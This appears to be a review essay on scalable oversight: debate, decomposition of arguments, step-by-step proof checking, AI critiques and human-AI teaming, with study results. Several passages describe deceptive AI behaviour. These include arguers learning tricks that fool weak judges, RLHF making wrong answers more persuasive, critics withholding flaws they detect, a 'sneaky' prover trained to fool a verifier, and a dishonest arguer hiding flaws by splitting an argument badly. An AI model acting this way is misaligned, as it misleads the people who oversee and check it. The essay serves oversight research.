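Many model judges are also biased by the order of the answers, with some preferring the first and others the second. In the 2024 study, this bias was often stronger in debates than in other formats. Randomising the order kept it from distorting average accuracy, and researchers can do the same with human judges.

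Some weaknesses are probably unique to model judges. A person is unlikely to mistake a sentence in Alice's solution for their own verdict. In the 2024 study, Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text from their own family. But people get bored and run out of time, and they may lack background knowledge that even a weak model has.

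Studies that used both human and model judges don't settle how well results with models predict results with people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that debate worked better than consultancy for both kinds of judge, whereas Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not weaker models. Model judges therefore seem useful for finding ways a method can fail. A method's success with them is harder to generalize to people, because a method that protects a model judge from its mistakes may not protect people from theirs.

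### What a matched human test would need

None of the training experiments described here tested the trained arguers on people. A good first step would be to save solutions and critiques from several stages of training, with and without debate, and show them to both people and the model judge. If the model judge accepted more and more wrong solutions as training went on but people didn't, the arguers would have learned tricks that work only on models.

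The participants should be able to follow the mathematics but not solve most of the problems themselves, since otherwise they wouldn't need the critic. One group would see only the solution, a second would also see a critique, and a third would see the solution, the critique and Alice's reply. Half of the solutions should be wrong, and the researchers should count mistakes on correct and incorrect solutions separately. They should also record whether participants tested the critic's claims, to see if the conditions Elasky and colleagues found hold for people.

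Such a test would be affordable but not small. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong solutions without a critique and 50% with one. Researchers would need about 390 verdicts on wrong solutions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Adding an equal number of right solutions brings the total to about 1,560 verdicts, or 520 hours of judging at 20 minutes per verdict.

Even then, people would be judging arguments from a model trained to persuade another model. Training against human judges might produce different tricks, and the only way to find them is to base the reward on human verdicts. Since people can't judge every attempt, researchers could train a model judge on human verdicts, as the 2024 debate-training study did, and collect new verdicts as the arguers change. They would also need to check regularly that the model judge's verdicts still matched people's, particularly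 on the arguments it rated most convincing.

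## Does splitting an argument into steps make it easier to check?

Decomposition splits an argument into parts, and different people or models check each part separately. A part may take minutes to check even when the whole argument would take days. In a debate, an arguer points the judge to the step that looks weakest, but decomposition doesn't require an opponent who knows where the flaw is. Proponents hope that many small, reliable judgments will add up to a reliable judgment of the whole.

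*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed using decomposition to train a model on questions too hard for any person to answer directly. In iterated amplification, a person gets a hard question, such as which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. The person asks copies of the model simpler questions, such as what each design would cost and how well it would serve particular passengers, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. In the next round, its copies can handle harder subquestions, so the person can answer harder questions with their help.

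In amplification, the model can learn from a person working with several copies of it as long as they do better together than one copy alone, even if the person divides the work inefficiently. Subquestions also come up in a debate, but the debaters answer them, and training rewards each debater for defending one answer to the main question. In amplification, a separate copy answers each subquestion and isn't rewarded for defending a side.

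Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of puzzle. In one, each of 64 items pointed to an item in the set, and the model had to work out where a given number of pointers led. To follow 32 pointers, one can ask where the first 16 lead and then where the next 16 lead from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. But a short program, not a person, split the questions, and the team acknowledges that the experiments don't test whether people can split real questions well.

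### One judge per step

The research organisation Ought tried similar ideas with people, under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists several early projects, including one where people worked together on programming puzzles. The experiment closest to checking a persuasive argument used film reviews.

In that experiment, Ought (2020) had someone read a review by film critic Roger Ebert and write a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same person then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second reader added quotations that counted against each step.

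Each judgment covered a single step, and the judges never saw the review. Some judges read a subclaim with the quotations for and against it and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others read the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

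| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 0% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 8% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, split into steps | 42% | 4% | 69% |

The false positive rate in the last row is the lowest for any real argument in the experiments described so far, but the judges also rejected more than half of the true claims. A judge who rejected every claim would have scored 51%.

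These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results. In the last row, a step failed if its most sceptical judge, roughly speaking, thought it less than 23% likely to be true. Under a different rule, which gave less weight to the most sceptical judge but required a likelihood above 50%, 9 of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed. The rule mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also couldn't show that adding subclaims worked better than giving judges quotations alone.

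### Forty steps

A rule that rejects an argument if any step fails becomes harsher as arguments get longer. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. If an argument has 40 steps and all of them are sound, the chance that the reviewer flags at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Suppose exactly one of the 40 steps is false, and the reviewer has time to check only ten, chosen at random. The false step has a one in four chance of being among them. If the reviewer catches 70% of the false steps they check, the chance of finding this one is 0.25 × 0.70 = 17.5%.

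Checking all 40 steps raises the chance of catching a false step to 70%, but false alarms make the overall verdict nearly useless. The reviewer flags at least one step in 96% of arguments that contain a false step and 87% of those that don't. A better procedure is to send every flagged step to a second reviewer and reject the argument only if both object to the same step.

| Procedure | Sound arguments rejected | Arguments with one false step rejected |
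|---|---|---|
| Check ten random steps | 40% | 50% |
| Check all 40 steps | 87% | 96% |
| Check all 40 steps, then recheck the flagged ones | 10% | 54% |

The recheck takes little work because the second reviewer sees only two or three steps per argument. But the last row assumes that both reviewers have the same error rates and make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for people with similar training.

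A 5% rate of false alarms is realistic. In *FindTheFlaws*, where specialists marked arguments sentence by sentence, the lawyer wrongly rejected 4% of the sound sentences. At that rate, a sound argument of 20 sentences would have a 56% chance of getting at least one false flag. The three clinicians who voted on surgery wrongly rejected 8%, which would raise that chance to 81%.

The arithmetic is less severe when the conclusion doesn't depend on every step, as in the earlier example of a drug that two-thirds of studies supported. Whoever combines the verdicts therefore has to know how much the conclusion depends on each step.

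### What judges of single steps miss

Judges could assess every step correctly and still accept a bad argument. Suppose a model argues that a tenant may leave in April because the tenant gave notice on 1 March, and a tenant who gives notice by 1 March may leave in April. The first step is true if "notice" includes the tenant's phone call to the landlord, but the second is true only if it means written notice. If two judges each see only one step, both could reasonably accept the step they see, even though the conclusion is wrong. Somebody has to see both steps together to catch the change in meaning.

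Ought asked judges whether the subclaims supported the main claim, but the judges found this hard. One false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the critic emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that nothing in the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics.

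Nine false claims passed under the more lenient rule, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that evidence of some kind was missing. The second reader couldn't warn them because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and it is hard to show with a quotation that something is missing. Ought suggests also letting rebuttals include explanations.

Short quotations can also mislead when they are genuine. To support the false claim that a film was about high-school activists, one argument quoted the critic calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The critic meant that they were immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one had graduated from college. These clues were spread across the review, so the second reader would have struggled to fit them into a 200-character quotation.

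A model that works on one part at a time can make the same mistake. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, although it could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People rated each summary only against the text it was made from, so they didn't have to read the book. Each rating from someone who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

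In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A rater who compared the summary with only that passage might well have accepted it. Wu and colleagues also expect trouble with mystery novels, where a detail's importance may become clear only at the end, and with feelings that build through hints too small to include in any chapter's summary.

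To test the finished summaries, the team had people read 40 recent books in full. Whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Newer models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it up, but a rater who hasn't read the novel still can't tell whether the summary is right.

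### Who chooses the split?

A dishonest arguer could exploit all of these weaknesses if it wrote the steps itself. It could change a word's meaning between two steps or end a quotation just before the sentence that corrects it. It could also divide the argument so that nobody can locate the flaw, as in the obfuscated arguments Barnes and Christiano described. A judge would then have to notice that the split was bad.

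*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether splitting programs into parts helped people repair them. The researchers asked 30 programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. Eleven were experts, including six medallists in national or international contests. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones. The human part of the study took 177 hours. Wen and Zhong also led the study of how RLHF made wrong answers more convincing.

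The programmers worked on either the original program or a version that a model had split into named parts, each with a description of its task. Software checked that both versions gave the same outputs, to make sure that splitting the program hadn't fixed or added any bugs.

The team measured how useful a split was by recording what share of the official tests the program passed at each moment while someone repaired it. They called the area under that curve the split's assistive value:

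assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time *t*) d*t*

If a program passes 40% of its tests for the first 10 minutes and, once repaired, all of them for the remaining 50, its assistive value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. If the repair takes 40 minutes instead, the value is 36. The team then showed GPT-4 five pairs of splits, each with a better and a worse one, along with comments from people who had worked on them. From these examples it learned to criticise a new split, rewrite it and choose the most promising version.

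| Programmers | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30% | 63% |
| Experts | 57% | 90% |

With the learned splits, non-experts did about as well as experts without them. They also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass 68% of their tests on average. Non-experts fixed more than twice as many programs with the splits as without them. The increase was 33.3 percentage points, though the abstract gives it as "33.3% more problems". The splits made little difference on easy problems.

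In one case, the split program had one part for changing all the doors in a puzzle and another for changing a single door. From this division, a programmer could see that the program treated each door separately, without reading the details of either part. This was a mistake because the doors in the puzzle affected one another.

But when people only looked at two splits of a program, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 got 78% right after seeing the examples. If people can't recognise a helpful split, they probably won't notice when an arguer chooses an unhelpful one.

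The study doesn't establish how well splitting protects people from persuasive errors. Every program was faulty and the programmers' job was to fix it, so the study couldn't measure a false positive rate. Wen and colleagues also say they didn't test programs chosen because they had subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

### Models that check proofs step by step

Reading every step takes people a long time, so several research teams in 2026 had models do it, mostly for mathematical proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a format halfway between an ordinary proof and one that a computer can check. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a short argument in ordinary language. Each module also lists the earlier results it uses, and modules can't depend on each other in a circle.

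A model then checks the modules one at a time, assuming that the earlier results are correct. To catch errors in how the steps connect, the checker has to confirm that an earlier result's premises hold whenever a module uses it. In one olympiad proof, an early module showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later module took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} is a counterexample.

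On 200 model-written proofs for competition problems, this method found about 90% of the false steps. A model that read each proof whole found about as many but raised more false alarms. On 100 research papers with known errors, which were longer and harder, the modular method found significantly more of the errors. Running the check several times, and rejecting a proof if any run flagged an error, caught more errors but raised more false alarms, as the 40-step example would suggest. The method depends on the model rewriting the proof faithfully, since the checker reads only the rewritten modules.

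In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) had a model write out each step of a proof in more detail instead of just looking for mistakes. For each step, the model must list what comes from the proof itself, what comes from other work and what is routine background. If it can't fill in a step, it treats the step as a possible gap. Before rejecting a proof for a particular error, it must check again whether the error is real or just an unstated convention.

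Sun tested step-by-step checking on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged, ten of them invalid. A model that read each proof whole caught eight of the ten, and step-by-step checking caught all ten. The other two contained false mathematics that looked rigorous and was unfamiliar to the model. With so few proofs, the difference could easily be chance.

The step-by-step checker also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. In one, the writer had assumed that a group was "linear", a property that specialists take for granted. The model lacked this background and did not add the assumption. A person from a neighbouring field might also have hesitated there. Someone writing for judges who see one step at a time would therefore have to state much that an expert would leave out, which makes the argument longer.

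False alarms were a bigger problem in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), where six models graded olympiad proofs under different instructions. A strict step-by-step instruction led them to accept almost no flawed proofs, but also to reject many correct ones. For GPT-5.2, it lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected) by 27 points. The team suspects that models concentrating on single steps miss parts of the proof's overall structure that would resolve an apparent inconsistency.

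Under a more general instruction, some judges had the opposite problem. When they noticed that a proof lacked a justification, they invented one and accepted the proof. Naik and colleagues made use of this habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then mark it as wrong if the repair was more than trivial. Combining specialised checks like this with general ones worked better than using one strict judge. Their final version passed a proof if at least 8 of 12 checks accepted it, and it raised the balanced accuracy of smaller models by up to 9 points.

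### Proofs that a computer can check

A fully formal proof splits an argument into steps as far as possible. The author writes it in a programming language such as Lean, in which every symbol has one meaning and every step must follow by a fixed rule. A program then checks all the steps. It almost never rejects a valid step or accepts an invalid one, so a proof with 40,000 steps is about as trustworthy as one with 40. The program also checks how the steps connect and rejects any step that uses an unstated premise.

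Until recently, writing such proofs was too much work for most research. *Pseudo-Formalization* cites estimates that a piece of modern mathematics takes months or years of expert effort, even with AI help, partly because the libraries of formal definitions are incomplete. But some proofs now take far less time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. About ten thousand agents (copies of a model working with tools) spent 88 hours on the proof, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

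Mathematicians still had to review the result, including whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim, and they had not finished when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they had in mind. This proof concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, whereas most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without one.

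A mismatch can be much harder to see than that. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets customers overdraw, and a model proves in Lean that the balance minus the withdrawal is never below zero. If the statement uses natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it is true whatever the software does, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Every step of the proof would be valid, but the proof wouldn't show whether the software prevents overdrafts.

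A theorem can also be empty because its premises contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so Lean would accept a proof that an aircraft controller is safe under conditions that can never occur together. A reviewer therefore has to read the premises, the conclusion and the definitions behind both, and look for extra assumptions the author told Lean to accept without proof.

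This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof. But the reviewer has to understand both Lean and the subject, and if the model that wrote the formal statement also explains it fluently, the reviewer may believe that the statement and explanation match when they don't. It would be safer for the reviewer to write down the theorem they expect before reading the model's version. They could also test the definitions on simple cases, such as a customer with £3 who tries to withdraw £5.

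Most questions people ask language models depend on facts as well as logic. In the tenancy example, Lean could detect the switch from spoken to written notice if the formal version defined the two kinds of notice separately, but somebody would still have to find out whether the tenant made the phone call.

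## Do critiques and clearer writing help people find errors?

A judge checking the argument about the tenant could read the whole lease, or a model could point them to the clause that requires written notice. With a critique like this, the judge only has to decide whether an alleged error is real, rather than search for one that may not exist. In an argument with 40 steps, that could mean checking one step closely instead of all of them.

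But critics also raise false alarms. Suppose, in an invented example, that 750 of 1,000 answers are right, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. It will object to 200 wrong answers and 225 right ones. A judge who always believes the critic will be right 72.5% of the time, compared with 75% for Ann, who accepts every answer.

A critique helps only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones, which may be as hard as judging the answer. A critique is also a persuasive argument, and people who deferred to the answer may defer to the critique instead. Critics trained against a weak model judge learned to bluff, and the freelancers who got research suggestions from GPT-4 could not tell which were useful. If a critic finds no errors, the judge may wrongly conclude that there are none.

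### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One critique corrected a summary that had set a story in a medieval kingdom instead of a video game. The team asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some participants also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt with a click.

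People who read a model's critiques of summaries listed about 50% more flaws. When the same model had written the summaries, they found at least one flaw in 78% of them, compared with 54% without the critiques. Some of the extra flaws may not have been real, because the model had to write critiques even of perfect summaries.

A better test used summaries in which the writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. The writers also judged whether each flaw people listed was a valid criticism. The valid share was almost the same without critiques (73%) as with them (71%). Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

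Even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws. All of these summaries had a flaw, so the experiment couldn't measure how often critiques lead people to reject a good summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. The task was also fairly easy, taking about ten minutes at most, so the benefit of critiques might be larger or smaller on harder material.

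### Flaws that models recognise but leave out

A critic can only help with the flaws it mentions. To test whether models recognise flaws they don't mention, the team compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries by the same model. In the first, the model scored how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the team kept the one with the lower score. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how serious each critique was, and the team kept the summary with the less serious problem. If the scores lead to better choices than the critiques, the model detects something that its critiques leave out.

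For summaries, the scores led to better choices than the critiques did, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. The same was true of some logic puzzles, but the critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension.

Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor without detecting what is wrong with this one, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model is withholding a specific objection. Either way, a judge who sees only a mild critique may be too reassured. Developers could also show the score, but the judge would have to take it on trust. These were 2022 models, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the gap.

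### Bugs found and bugs invented

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises programs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one, so the team would know what a good critique should mention. Contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the team used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

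CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. According to the team, the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't always know the software libraries involved.

Other reviewers started from a draft by CriticGPT, which they could edit. The team compared the three arrangements on programs whose bugs an earlier reviewer had already caught:

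| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person editing CriticGPT's draft | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People mostly kept or deleted the comments in CriticGPT's draft critiques and less often added their own. They therefore improved the critiques by removing bad objections rather than by finding bugs CriticGPT had missed.

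The more problems a critique alleges, the more likely it is to include the real one, along with some that don't exist. The team could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of a program and choosing the one with the highest value of:

predicted rating + *λ* × number of passages criticised

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance between the two than CriticGPT did alone at any setting McAleese and colleagues tried. The researchers don't know which balance would be best for training a model.

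The answer probably depends on how many of the programs work. An invented bug wastes a reviewer's time when every program has a real bug, as in these tests, but it could lead the reviewer to reject a good program when most of them work. The experiment measured whether critiques mentioned the known bug, not whether reviewers then judged the program correctly.

The team also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

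This comparison mixes two effects, because CriticGPT both selected the answers and supplied the objections. There was also no answer key, so a bad objection may have persuaded some reviewers. But the reviewers didn't report a serious problem in three-quarters of cases, so they weren't accepting every objection.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to make the answer itself more legible, meaning easier to check. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its solutions less legible. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge.

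Their alternative uses a larger model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, which scores each solution from 0 to 1 according to how likely it is to be right. The researchers know the correct answers, and repeat these steps:

1. They train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. They instruct the prover to be "helpful" on half of the problems and "sneaky" on the other half.
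3. They reward the helpful prover for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. They return to the first step with the new solutions, so that the verifier can learn from the ones that fooled it.

The reward has to prevent the helpful prover from doing what Wen's models did and making its wrong answers more convincing. If *v* is the verifier's score, a simple rule that meets the team's conditions would be:

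reward = 1 + *v* if the solution suits the prover's role, and 0 if it doesn't

Under this rule, the helpful prover gets no reward for a wrong solution, however convincing. Between two right solutions, it gets more reward for the one with the higher score, so it learns to write solutions that a weaker model can follow. The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from rewarding neatness alone. If neat solutions always scored well, the sneaky prover would write neat wrong ones, and the verifier would have to learn to distinguish them from right ones in the next round.

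The debate-training experiments didn't test their trained arguers on people, but Kirchner and colleagues had people check the prover's solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The same things seemed to make a solution easy or hard to check for people as for a small model, which surprised the team.

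These two trends don't show that people got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If most of the helpful prover's solutions were right, people who had become more willing to accept any well-written solution would produce the same pattern. The important figure in practice is how often people accept the helpful prover's own mistakes, because a developer would release that prover.

The helpful prover solved more problems than it had before training, but fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers. The team calls this gap a legibility tax, and it narrowed in later rounds but did not disappear. Training also requires an answer key. The people in this study lacked time more than ability, since the problems came from school mathematics. A proof in an unfamiliar field might remain hard to check even if a model wrote it as clearly as possible.

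### Evidence without a verdict

For many factual claims, even a clear explanation isn't enough, because the judge needs evidence from elsewhere. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how much of an AI fact-checker's work people should see. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by careful raters. The fact-checker ran 50 times per sentence, each time searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about the claim and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

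The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people without its help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's vote. The team then showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to different groups and compared how individual raters did on these sentences.

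| What raters saw | Accuracy where the fact-checker was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Quotations helped people when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so overall they did no better than people without help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates this risk with a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation and always defers to it. Another group saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. This neither helped nor harmed them, perhaps because they ignored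 both write-ups.

Jain and colleagues then combined the two sources, using the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise the majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, 3.6 percentage points more than the fact-checker alone. That figure may be slightly too high, because the team chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

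The raters also improved with practice. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with people who had no help, so practice may explain part of the earlier gain. By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

### Fewer corrections

Jain also led a broader study, in which help had a worse effect. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or whether a plan was unsafe. Some people saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short justification. Others saw the question split into smaller ones, many of which Gemini had already answered. At least three people answered each question with each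 kind of help, and the study used their most common answer.

Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three candidates and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on questions that Sonnet, the helping model, had got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidates and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. Sonnet was wrong on about 347 of every 1,000 questions. By these figures, people without help answered about 127 of those 347 correctly, while people who saw the candidates answered only about 71 correctly.

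The candidates were meant to help people notice when Sonnet's first choice was wrong. When one of the other two candidates was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, which is worse than picking at random. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so its first choice probably also looked most plausible to them.

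People also did worse on safety questions with help. Without it, they recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% when they saw the candidates and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the drop.

### When the advisers agree

A judge who sees two models disagree knows that at least one of them is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models try to settle such disagreements before a judge decided. The two models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and then each kept its answer or adopted the other's, for up to five turns. The judges were weaker models, not people.

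On 620 hard questions where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer, average judge accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% for debate and 57.0% for reading two independent sets of arguments. But the more accurate model in each pair had started with the right answer 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who knew which model that was could have done better by copying its starting answer.

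The method left the judge little to decide, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases. When they did, the judge whose behaviour the team reports in detail accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. It almost never rejected an answer that both models had wrongly agreed on, which the team calls an agreement trap. People might be more suspicious, but they too would lack the clearest sign of an error, which is disagreement between the models. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally trying to be right, so the experiment can't show what would happen if one of them were not.

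### Better than people, worse than the AI

People who use AI help often end up more accurate than they were alone but less accurate than the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found this pattern in a meta-analysis of 420 papers about people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

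The team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. Most of them used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues give its results for people and AI together as a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against whichever of people or AI did better alone. The two analyses share almost no experiments, so the later one is close to an independent replication.

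In the newer analysis, AI helped people most when it was better at the task than they were, and it helped more when it explained its advice. We would expect both results if people mostly followed that advice, so neither result shows that explanations help people catch errors.

The averages cover very different tasks, including creative work, and results varied widely. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers made only small checks. Even when people do worse than the AI, human checking can still be worthwhile because the AI may be deceptive.

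### When help adds only confidence

Help is informative when it gives judges something they can check and would otherwise have missed. For example, suppose a critic says that a tenant's argument about notice is weak. The judge can check this if the critic quotes the clause that requires written notice, but otherwise can only decide whether to believe the critic.

How much this helps depends on the judge. Quotations stopped making a difference to Jain's raters once they had enough practice, presumably because the raters could find similar evidence themselves. A judge who doesn't understand leases may not realise that another clause makes an exception for phone calls. If a copy of the model that misread the lease writes the critique, it may well misread the lease too, so its approval should add little to the judge's confidence.

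Experiments can detect the difference by measuring how often people agree with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Without help, Jain's raters agreed with the fact-checker on about 71% of the sentences it got right and 39% of those it got wrong, a gap of about 33 points. With the quotations, they agreed on 79% and 36%, a gap of 43 points, so they were better at telling when to trust the fact-checker.

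Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice, and testing this on answers that models get wrong with high confidence. People may never see such answers if a system sends them only the cases a model is unsure about. The published figures in Jain's study imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, and that it was confident enough in about 125 of them that the combined system would have accepted its verdict without asking anyone.
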